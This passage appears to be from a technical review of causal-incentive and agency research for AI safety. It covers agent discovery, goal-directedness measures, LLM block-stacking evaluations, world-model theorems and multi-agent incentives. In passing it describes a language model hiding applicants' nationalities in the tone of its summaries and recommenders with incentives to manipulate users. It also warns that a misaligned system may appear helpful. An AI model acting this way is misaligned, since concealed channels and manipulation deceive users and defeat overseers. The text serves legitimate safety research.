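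Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct influence diagram under five assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties in a fixed order. The experimenter must be able to give each variable any function of its direct causes. Each agent's decisions and utilities must form a connected group, separate from those of other agents. Only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming terminal arrows.

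The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption, which is that only agents adapt in this way. A critic of the definition would say that some other things do too. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure fits the theory of influence diagrams, but it doesn't show that everything the procedure labels an agent is one.

The procedure can also fail when the assumption about separate groups doesn't hold. If a person and a robot share a utility, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. It can miss an agent that benefits from its policy but not from its individual decisions. Suppose a shopkeeper gains nothing by prosecuting a thief, but her reputation for doing so keeps other thieves away. No causal path leads from her decision to her utility, so the procedure labels the decision and the utility as chance variables.

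### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic systems show why it matters which variables are decisions. The actor's action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. The actor's objective is to get a high score from the critic, and the critic's objective is to predict the reward accurately.

Suppose a robot can press a red button or a green one, and only red brings a reward. After training, the critic gives red the higher score and the actor presses red. If we swap the buttons' effects and retrain, the critic's scores change and the actor presses green. But if we swap the effects and hold the critic's scores fixed, the actor keeps pressing red. The mechanised graph therefore has arrows from the mechanism of the state to the critic's policy and from the critic's policy to the actor's, but none directly from the mechanism of the state to the actor's policy.

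We could draw the influence diagram for this system in three ways.

| Who counts as an agent | Instrumental control incentive on the state and the reward | Is the diagram accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the critic | no | no |
| The actor and the critic, separately | the single-agent test doesn't apply | yes |
| One agent that chooses actions to get reward, with the critic left out | yes | yes, but with less detail |

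Christiano used the diagram in the top row to question the reliability of incentive analysis. Neither the state nor the reward is on a directed path from the critic's scores to its utility, so neither passes the test for an instrumental control incentive, even though the system learns to change the state to get reward. The procedure labels the actor's action a decision too, which rules out this diagram.

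The procedure recovers the diagram with two agents, but this doesn't settle the incentives, because the definition of an instrumental control incentive covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers need a new definition for the influence that the actor and critic exert jointly. For now, a modeller can get the intuitive answer by leaving out the critic. The mechanised graph also provides some evidence, because it shows that the actor's policy adapts, through the critic, to how actions change the state. Kenton and colleagues treat such adaptation as a sign that influence is goal-directed rather than incidental.

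The same method explains why rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a frozen user model predicts can fail if developers fit the model to ordinary click records. If posts affected opinions differently, the records would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and the recommender's policy. Only the mechanised graph shows this dependence. The influence diagram is the same whether or not the user model depends on how posts change opinions, and in both cases it shows no instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

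Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no mechanism except an agent's policy has incoming arrows. This restriction is serious because developers often build a system's objective from data about the people it will influence.

### Thermostats, moths and frozen policies

People often object that broad definitions of agency include thermostats. By the adaptation definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent.

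Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. A trained policy that no longer learns usually isn't an agent, because it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

They don't discuss evolution, but a similar answer seems to apply to it. A moth whose colour hides it from birds won't change colour if the trees darken. But natural selection may make the moths darker over many generations, and it wouldn't if colour had no effect on survival. The population and the process of selection therefore meet the definition, at least approximately, with colour as the decision and reproductive success as the utility.

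Many people would find it odd to call a moth's colour a decision. The definition doesn't require planning or self-awareness, both of which the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo included in his account of goal-directed systems. This makes it somewhat less like the ordinary concept of agency, but it helps predict what will adapt. A recommender that developers no longer train won't find new ways to agitate users, but one they retrain every week on recent clicks might.

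A system can sometimes adapt even after it is frozen. GPT-4 was already trained when Ward and colleagues ran their "banana" test, yet it changed its approach within the conversation when it learned that its words would have different effects. A frozen language model can therefore behave like the mouse if someone tells it what has changed.

The adaptation test can also give a different result from Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention. A thermostat passes the intention test, but it isn't an agent by itself, because it responds to the temperature and not to changes in what its switch does. Researchers who use both definitions would have to accept that a system can have intentions without being an agent, or apply the intention test only to systems that pass the adaptation test.

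### Goals as predictions

The adaptation test gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also objects that the answer depends on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. The same system can be drawn with or without mechanism nodes, and the test finds an agent only if they are included. The paper proposes a measure that needs no such labels, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

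MEG is based on Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict what it does. To use this idea, we need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. For a single decision, MacDermott and colleagues use the policies

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid o) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid d, o\,])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid d', o\,])},$$

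where $o$ is what the agent observes and $\beta$ represents how reliably it pursues the goal. If $\beta$ is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it chooses the best option more and more often. For each level of expected utility, the formula gives the most random policy that reaches it, so the prediction assumes as little as possible about the agent.

MEG is the improvement in prediction over random guessing, using the best value of $\beta$. With $n$ options,

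$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid O) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

Suppose another mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives probability 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese. The average log probability this prediction gives to the mouse's choice is $0.8 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -0.50$, using natural logarithms. Random guessing gives $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the mouse's score is $-0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$.

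| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG for getting the cheese |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The bottom row is correct because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always finds it, and $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such policies a negative score instead.

Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving $\beta$ then gives the same predictions. The score is always 0 for a goal that the system can't affect. The highest possible score is larger when a system has more decisions or more options, because there is more behaviour for the goal to explain.

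We can also use MEG when we don't know the system's goal. We choose some target variables and find the utility function over them that best predicts the system's behaviour. For example, we might suspect that a recommender is trying to influence users' preferences but not know in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues also prove a result about instrumental goals. If a decision can affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier variable. An agent with a goal for next week should therefore also appear goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow.

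One experiment tested MEG in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal while the wind pushes it towards a cliff. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the MEG for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to almost 0. A second test made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. For goals of one to four squares, the best policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. The larger goals gave lower scores than the single square because more policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal.

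### What prediction can miss

MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any policy that doesn't randomise gets the highest possible score if the target is its own actions, since we can invent a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative. Conversely, a system can get a low score because the chosen variables leave out the one its goal concerns. Calculating the score requires running different policies in the environment, and may be impractical if the environment is large.

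MEG is also limited because it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations that actually arise. In our recommender example, both recommenders always show the political post and agitate users, but only one gains clicks by agitating them. Both get the highest score, 0.69, for agitating users, so MEG can't distinguish a means from a side effect. Even the rock gets the highest possible score for reducing the flow of water, if we treat its size as a decision and no other size would block the pipe as well.

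The agent trained in CoinRun raises the same difficulty. During training, the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level predicted its behaviour equally well, and only moving the coin distinguished them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG after interventions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones, which would restore the main advantage of the adaptation test. They leave this use of MEG to future work.

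### How hard language models try

A system can also get a low MEG score because it lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate skill from effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its capabilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

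A score of 1 means the system does as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

Two mice show how this differs from MEG. One has a poor sense of smell, which points to the correct side 80% of the time, and always follows it. The other always knows where the cheese is but wanders the wrong way one time in five. Both find the cheese 80% of the time. If our model includes the position of the cheese but not its smell, both have a MEG of 0.19. By the newer measure, the first mouse scores $(0.8-0.5)/(0.8-0.5) = 1$ and the second scores $(0.8-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.6$. (If we added the smell to the model as what the first mouse observes, its MEG would rise to 0.69.)

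The researchers gave eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three, four or five simulated blocks, and ran each model 30 times on each version. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall. In two of the tasks, the models had to measure the blocks. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

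| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height | estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | work out the two towers and build them | the same, and building a given arrangement |
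| Combined | do the same with blocks of unknown height | all of the above |

In the tasks that involved building two towers, the program replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes distracted the model with a Wikipedia passage.

To find out how well a model could have done at information gathering, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by an agent that made errors of this size and always used the two blocks that seemed tallest. For example, if the simulated agent's towers averaged 18 cm, random pairs gave 15 cm and the model built towers of 17 cm, the model's score would be $2/3$.

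Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built the towers without taking them. The towers were less equal than they could have been.

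More skilled models did not always score higher on goal-directedness. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes in the combined task but scored very highly, because they made similar mistakes when they only had to build.

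The models' ranking was roughly the same across the four tasks, and it mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of each model. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it remained well below what its abilities allowed.

A low score could also reflect the length of the conversation, since models may do worse in long ones. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate steps within one conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length wasn't the whole explanation. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. The researchers accept that such training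 may lower scores, because they want to measure how far a model pursues the goal it is given, whatever other goals it has.

The method also assumes that models use their abilities more fully on the separate steps than on the whole task. If a model underused its abilities on both, the researchers would underestimate those abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. The results come from a single simulated environment and from models available in early 2025. The researchers left out models trained to reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies.

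For safety, we also need to know about goals that nobody gave the system. Neither a high nor a low score on block stacking rules out such goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with misaligned goals may appear helpful because helpful behaviour serves those goals. It concludes that good behaviour alone is becoming weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable.

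### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices the observer makes. They start from a standard account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on such a choice.

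If someone feels their way with a stick, we could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Goals are even harder to pin down, because we can describe any system as pursuing one. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes we count. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

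Abel and colleagues cite *Discovering Agents* on the source of a system's actions. *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that its labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. In its example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. Three modellers who include different variables apply the same procedure and get different labels.

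| Variables in the model | Blueprint | Thermometer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | decision | chance | utility |
| Thermometer and reading | not included | decision | utility |
| Blueprint and thermometer | decision | utility | not included |

The labels differ, but the models are consistent. The designer chooses a blueprint to get a particular thermometer, and also wants it to give correct readings. Similarly, we can describe an actor-critic system as two agents or as one.

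Abel and colleagues are right that the question "Is this an agent?" has no complete answer until we say which system and which variables we mean. But they also make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They argue for their view philosophically, without formally defining a frame or giving a proof, and they leave open which principles should guide the choice. One principle they consider is Dennett's, which would favour the frame that best predicts or explains what a system does.

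Even without such a principle, some descriptions are wrong. The diagram with the critic as the only agent has the same variables as the diagram with two agents, and experiments on those variables rule out the critic-only diagram. The broken thermostat also fails the adaptation test for its supposed goal, because it would set the temperature to 20° whatever effect this had. Choosing this test is itself part of choosing a frame, as Abel and colleagues could reply, but people who agree on the test and the variables can still settle by experiment whether a description is wrong.

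The choice of variables matters most when someone has a reason to prefer one answer about whether a system is an agent. A company that retrains its recommender every week on users' clicks could truthfully say that the recommender, frozen between updates, isn't an agent. To check for incentives to agitate users, an auditor would have to include the weekly training in the causal model.

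## What the definitions assume about the world and the agent

To find out whether a recommender has an incentive to agitate its users, an analyst has to draw a causal model of the recommender and everything it affects, and the answer will be right only if the model is right. The definitions in the previous sections assume that the analyst knows the causal graph, that the agent understands its world and pursues its goal well, that there is only one agent making one decision, and that the model contains the variables that matter.

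### Knowing which way the arrows point

Two models can give the same probabilities under every policy and still have different incentives. Everitt and colleagues show this with two pairs of diagrams. In the first pair, one diagram has an arrow that the other lacks, as with the two recommenders whose logs were identical. The diagrams in the second pair differ in the direction of one arrow.

This example is a version of the second pair. A program in a shop sees whether a queue has formed and decides whether to open a second till. A queue forms on half of all days, and the local news mentions the shop on exactly those days. The news may attract the queue, or the queue may attract the reporters. Each day, the program gets 1 point if there is a queue, and 1 point if it opens the second till when there is a queue or keeps it closed when there isn't. Its best policy is to open the second till when,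 and only when, it sees a queue, which earns 1.5 points a day on average.

If the news causes the queue, a planted story on a quiet day would produce a queue and the program would open the second till, so the news has a response incentive. Control of the news would be worth 0.5 points, because the program could have a queue every day and earn 2. If the queue attracts the reporters, a planted story has no effect, so the news has neither a response incentive nor value of control. Someone would have to plant a story to find out which model is right, because neither the shop's records nor experiments with the program's policy could settle it.

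Developers can rarely run such an experiment on every variable in a diagram. Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the arrows because they follow from the design of the agent and its objective. For example, a company knows what its recommender observes and how logged clicks determine its reward. That covers the arrows at the two ends of the diagram, but the arrows in the middle depend on how people behave, which the company didn't design. It would still need to find out whether political posts agitate people and whether agitated people click more.

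A better defence is that other ways of predicting or designing incentives need causal knowledge too. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, prove a result of this kind about people who change their behaviour to get a better score from a classifier. In their example, a software company scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the score has encouraged them to improve, but if good engineers just tend to contribute more, the applicants have gamed the score. The company's data on past applicants could fit either explanation.

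Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average change in the quality the classifier is supposed to predict, here engineering skill, after people adapt to it. They prove that if a designer could always find a classifier that produces improvement, or recognise that none exists, the designer could also find the direction of every arrow in a causal graph, given only which variables are directly connected.

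Suppose $A$ and $B$ are connected. We ask the designer for a classifier that would lead people to raise $B$ when they lose nothing by changing $A$ and would lose more than they could gain by changing anything else. If the designer finds one, $A$ causes $B$; if none exists, the arrow runs from $B$ to $A$. Repeating this for each connection gives the whole graph.

The proof assumes that whenever one variable directly causes another, some change to the cause would raise the average of the effect. This holds for a broad class of models, but not, for example, for one where the cause affects only how much the effect varies.

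There is also no simple shortcut, such as checking that a classifier uses only causes of the desired quality. A hiring test that measures only an effect of skill can still lead people to become more skilled, if that is the easier way to raise their result.

Miller and colleagues say that designers can still create good incentives despite the theorem, because they can do causal inference, for instance by running experiments. The theorem is about people's incentives, so it applies to AI systems only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because we can't work out whether the till program would gain by planting stories unless we know what effect stories have.

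### Agents that fall short of the best policy

Trained systems often miss the optimal policy, and even a small shortfall can invalidate a prediction that assumes optimality. Suppose a neutral post gets 3 clicks, while a political post gets 2 from its appeal and 1.01 from agitating users. Every optimal policy then shows the political post and agitates users. But a recommender that always shows the neutral post agitates nobody and gets only 0.01 fewer clicks.

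Predictions are more reliable when the agent would lose more by choosing a worse action. In the original example, the political post gets 4 clicks and the neutral post gets 3, so a recommender whose average is within 0.1 clicks of the best possible must show the political post at least 90% of the time. This argument requires knowing how much the agent would lose and how close it comes to the optimum, neither of which the diagram shows.

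### Whether the agent knows how its world works

An agent may also know less about its environment than the analyst does. A recommender that has never shown anyone a political post may not have learned that agitated users click more, so it might not act on an incentive that the analyst's diagram shows. However, two theorems suggest that sufficiently capable agents learn how their environments work.

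*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in that environment. For example, suppose the till program can no longer see the queue and relies on the news instead. Someone then starts planting stories, and the program can identify them. It should still open the second till after a planted story if news draws queues, but it should ignore planted stories if queues draw reporters. A program that gets this right must in effect have learned whether news causes queues or queues cause news, which it can't have learned from its past data.

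The proof reconstructs the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose there is a queue on one day in five, but we don't know this. The program now sees neither the queue nor the news. We tell it that we will hire people to form a queue with probability $q$, and otherwise leave things alone. The chance of a queue is then

$$q + 0.2\,(1-q).$$

The program should start opening the second till when this reaches one half, at $q = 0.375$. We can calculate the 0.2 from the value of $q$ at which we see it switch. If we also plant a story every day and the program switches at a different $q$, the news must affect the queue.

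This method recovers the graph and the probabilities for all variables that influence utility, under the following assumptions:

- The decision does not affect utility by way of anything else in the environment.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment.
- The agent responds optimally to every random mixture of local changes. A local change sets, shifts or flips a variable without depending on any other variable.
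- The model includes all common causes of its variables.

Even then, the theorem covers only "almost all" models. It excludes finely tuned ones, such as a model in which a variable changes the spread of utility but not its average.

Richens and Everitt also relax the assumption that the agent responds optimally. If it does slightly worse than the best policy after each change, we can still recover an approximate causal model. When the agent's losses are small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to them. We may also miss weak arrows. Conversely, they prove that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies after such changes.

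The first assumption in the list severely limits the theorem's use in incentive analysis, because it excludes the paths through the environment that instrumental control incentives require. The theorem therefore applies to the till program and the grade predictor, but not to a recommender that gets clicks by changing people's moods.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change the world. Here a world model gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. They assume that there are finitely many states, the agent can always see which one it is in, the probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also be able to pursue many different goals, each a sequence of at most $n$ steps, where $n > 1$. For each goal, the agent's chance of success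 must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

We can then use the agent's choices to estimate the probability $P$ of any transition, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

To get the estimate, we give the agent pairs of goals that it can't achieve together and see which it pursues. For example, a robot might have to choose between making a bell ring more than 40 times in 100 pulls of a lever and making it ring at most 40 times. If the robot can influence the bell only by pulling the lever, its choice indicates which result is more likely. By varying the number 40, we can estimate how often a pull rings the bell.

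The theorem applies even to an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent. If such an agent is tested on goals of up to 101 steps, the error in the estimated probability of a transition is at most 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the error could be about 0.02, or twice the true value. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's conditions while knowing almost nothing about rare events, including some of those that matter most for safety.

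Richens and colleagues also consider agents that are optimal only at goals they can achieve with their next action. They prove that such an agent's choices place no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The agent might still have a world model, but we couldn't infer one from this behaviour.

Their kind of world model also leaves out how variables cause one another within a single step. If showing a post, agitating the user and getting clicks all happen in one step, the model includes the results of each post but not whether the agitation caused the clicks. The model would therefore be the same for the two recommenders with identical logs.

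In his thesis, Carey gives several reasons why the 2024 theorem might not help designers. Real systems can't adapt to every change, so they may not have a full causal model. Even if a system has one, the model may be spread across thousands or millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or modify it. The theorem also implies only that agents know the effects of interventions, which isn't enough for the counterfactuals in the definitions of incentives, as in the example of the two towns and their lawns.

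Both theorems also require us to see how the agent would respond to a very large number of changes or goals. People who observe a system in ordinary use see much less, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* bounds what they can infer. Carey recommends testing whether leading systems contain causal models and finding ways to extract them. Researchers have begun such tests on programs that play chess and Othello.

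### Several decisions

A single-decision model can represent a long task by treating the agent's choice of a whole policy as the decision. This is mathematically sound, but it changes what the tests mean. Everything that happens during the task, including a shutdown command, now comes after the decision. The command can't influence the decision, so there is no response incentive on it, even if the chosen policy obeys every command.

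Treating all decisions but one as chance nodes avoids this problem. But the agent chooses its decisions together, so the tests may fail to rule out an incentive that no optimal combination of decisions would produce.

Researchers have made the most progress on which observations are material, meaning that the agent would do worse without them. In 2022, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues published a complete test for "soluble" diagrams, where we can find the best policy by working backwards from the last decision. This isn't always possible if the agent forgets things. Suppose a maintenance program checks a machine in the morning and marks it with a red or blue tag. In the evening, it sees only the tag and decides whether to repair the machine. We can't solve either decision first, because the best colour for a faulty machine depends on how the program will respond to each colour, and the best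 response depends on how it chose the colour.

In 2020, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim gave a test that also covers insoluble diagrams. It can prove that some observations are useless, but researchers don't know whether it finds every useless observation that can be identified from the diagram alone. Carey, Lee and Robin Evans proved that one of the test's conditions is necessary: if a diagram cannot meet it, the observation is material in at least one model with that diagram. When Carey finished his thesis in 2024, it was still unknown whether the other conditions are necessary.

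The main obstacle is that an agent can use its own decisions to pass information to itself. In one of Carey's examples, a fair coin picks out one of two hidden bits. At an early decision, the agent sees the coin and both bits, and passes on a single bit. At the final decision, it sees that bit, the coin, and a copy of the coin that is right 99% of the time. It must then name one of the hidden bits and state its value. The agent gets 10 if the value is right and 1 if it names the bit that the copy picks out.

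An agent that sees the coin can get 10.99 on average. Without seeing it, the agent does best by trusting the copy, which gives 10.95, so the coin is material. Carey then adds two more decisions between the copy and the utility. The agent can use these to encode how the coin landed, then recover the result at the final decision by comparing them. The agent now gets the maximum of 11 without seeing the coin at the final decision, so the coin is no longer material there.

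To prove that an observation is material, researchers have to rule out every such hidden route, and Carey found no general way to do so. The language model that hid loan applicants' nationalities in the tone of its summaries used one of these routes.

### Several agents

With more than one agent, an incentive can exist in one Nash equilibrium but not in another. Suppose two news apps have the same user, who becomes agitated only if both show a political post. As before, neutral posts have an appeal of 3, political posts have an appeal of 2, and agitation adds 2 clicks for each app. The table gives the first app's clicks, then the second's.

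| | Second app: neutral | Second app: political |
|---|---|---|
| First app: neutral | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| First app: political | 2, 3 | 4, 4 |

In one Nash equilibrium both apps show neutral posts, in another both show political posts, and in a third each app picks a post at random with equal probability. When both show political posts, each app has an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood, because its clicks would fall from 4 to 2 if the user were as calm as after a neutral post. When both show neutral posts, neither app has this incentive, because the user would stay calm even if one app switched.

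An analyst could ask whether an incentive is present in every equilibrium or in at least one. Checking for at least one is usually more useful for safety, since developers may not know which equilibrium their systems will reach.

Structural causal games, which the definition of deception uses, can express such questions. They build on Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams, which people can use to split a large game into smaller, easier ones. But researchers still lack a definition of instrumental control incentives that covers joint influence, as in the actor-critic example.

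*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends the single-agent model instead. It first adds constraints on decisions. In one example, a consumer divides her money between two periods and can't spend more than she has. In a causal influence diagram, an arrow into a decision represents information, but here it can also represent a limit on the available options. The difference matters for response incentives because a consumer who spends less after a pay cut might be adjusting her plans, or she might have run out of money.

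They also let modellers leave some inputs unspecified and join models together. In the consumer example, savings connect the two periods, so we can solve the second period and then use the result to solve the first. An analyst could perhaps use the same approach to join one model of a recommender to several models of its users.

A structural causal decision process repeats such a model over time and can represent how the agent forms memories and the resources this takes. The partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its world, instead assumes that the agent forms rational beliefs from what it observes. The structural causal decision process is therefore better suited to agents with limited memory or computing power, including people.

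Benthall and Lujan cover only one agent and leave models with several agents to future work. Their framework is mainly for building and solving models and doesn't include new tests for incentives. Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that causal diagrams struggle to represent causal relationships that change over time. Benthall and Lujan's framework may not solve this problem, since repeating the same diagram in every period works best when those relationships stay the same.

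### Choosing the variables

A diagram with correct arrows can still leave out an important variable. If a model of the recommender has no node for sleep, nobody can use it to check whether the recommender keeps people awake. The theorem about robust agents doesn't help find missing variables, because it takes the set of variables as given. Richens and Everitt say that adding new variables to an environment isn't naturally an intervention on the old ones.

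Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule for which variables to include in the graph. If two included variables share an effect, that effect must be included too. Suppose someone is deciding whether to drink orange juice and whether to take a medicine. If she thinks they don't interact, she can judge the value of each separately. But if she learns that together they cause a nasty side effect, she has to add it to her model and revise her judgments.

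The rule also applies to how a model combines utilities. Vassend points out that modellers often assume, for convenience, that total utility is a sum. This can be wrong when things are valuable only together. For example, a modeller who gives a left shoe and a right shoe separate utilities would conclude that one shoe is worth half as much as a pair. The modeller can avoid this mistake by including the shoes' shared effect, which is being able to walk comfortably.

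Vassend's proposal goes further by specifying which judgments of value should be independent of one another. Suppose a doctor is considering an antibiotic that may relieve a patient's symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor for the reaction. Once we know whether the symptoms improved and whether the reaction occurred, learning whether the patient has the risk factor doesn't change the value of giving the drug. In general, once we know a variable's direct effects, the value we place on the variable should be independent of everything that isn't one of its causes.

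This is a principle about how people should value things, so it can help designers decide what to put in a model. It is less useful for describing an existing AI system, which may have been trained on an objective that ignores side effects. The principle also can't guarantee that the list of variables is complete. Vassend describes including all shared effects as a tentative assumption that depends on what we know about the world. Some things that affect our values, such as whether utilitarianism is true, can't be variables in a causal graph.

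### Beyond yes-or-no answers

Tests based only on the diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger. Carey found this limiting in his work on shutdown, which depended on exactly how a system responds to a request.

He therefore recommends starting from a safety problem and using incentive concepts where they help, rather than developing concepts and then looking for uses. One problem he suggests is how to get AI systems to explain their decisions. Response incentives could identify which observations would change an optimal decision. But a good explanation would also have to include how much each observation mattered, and the system might be unable to explain itself even if it had an incentive to.

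Carey considers the work successful at organising ideas about AI safety. For example, it showed that several existing proposals all removed an instrumental control incentive on a delicate part of the world. He considers it partly successful for designing safe systems, because few researchers had applied it in practical experiments by 2024.

To stop a recommender from manipulating its users' preferences with a path-specific objective, developers need either the system's own causal model of the manipulation or a good estimate of how preferences would change without it. Most leading systems aren't built around causal models, and data on users can be expensive. The safer system may also perform worse than the original.

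MONA avoids part of this difficulty. Developers who use it don't have to estimate how the world would have changed without the system, but they depend on the overseer's foresight instead.
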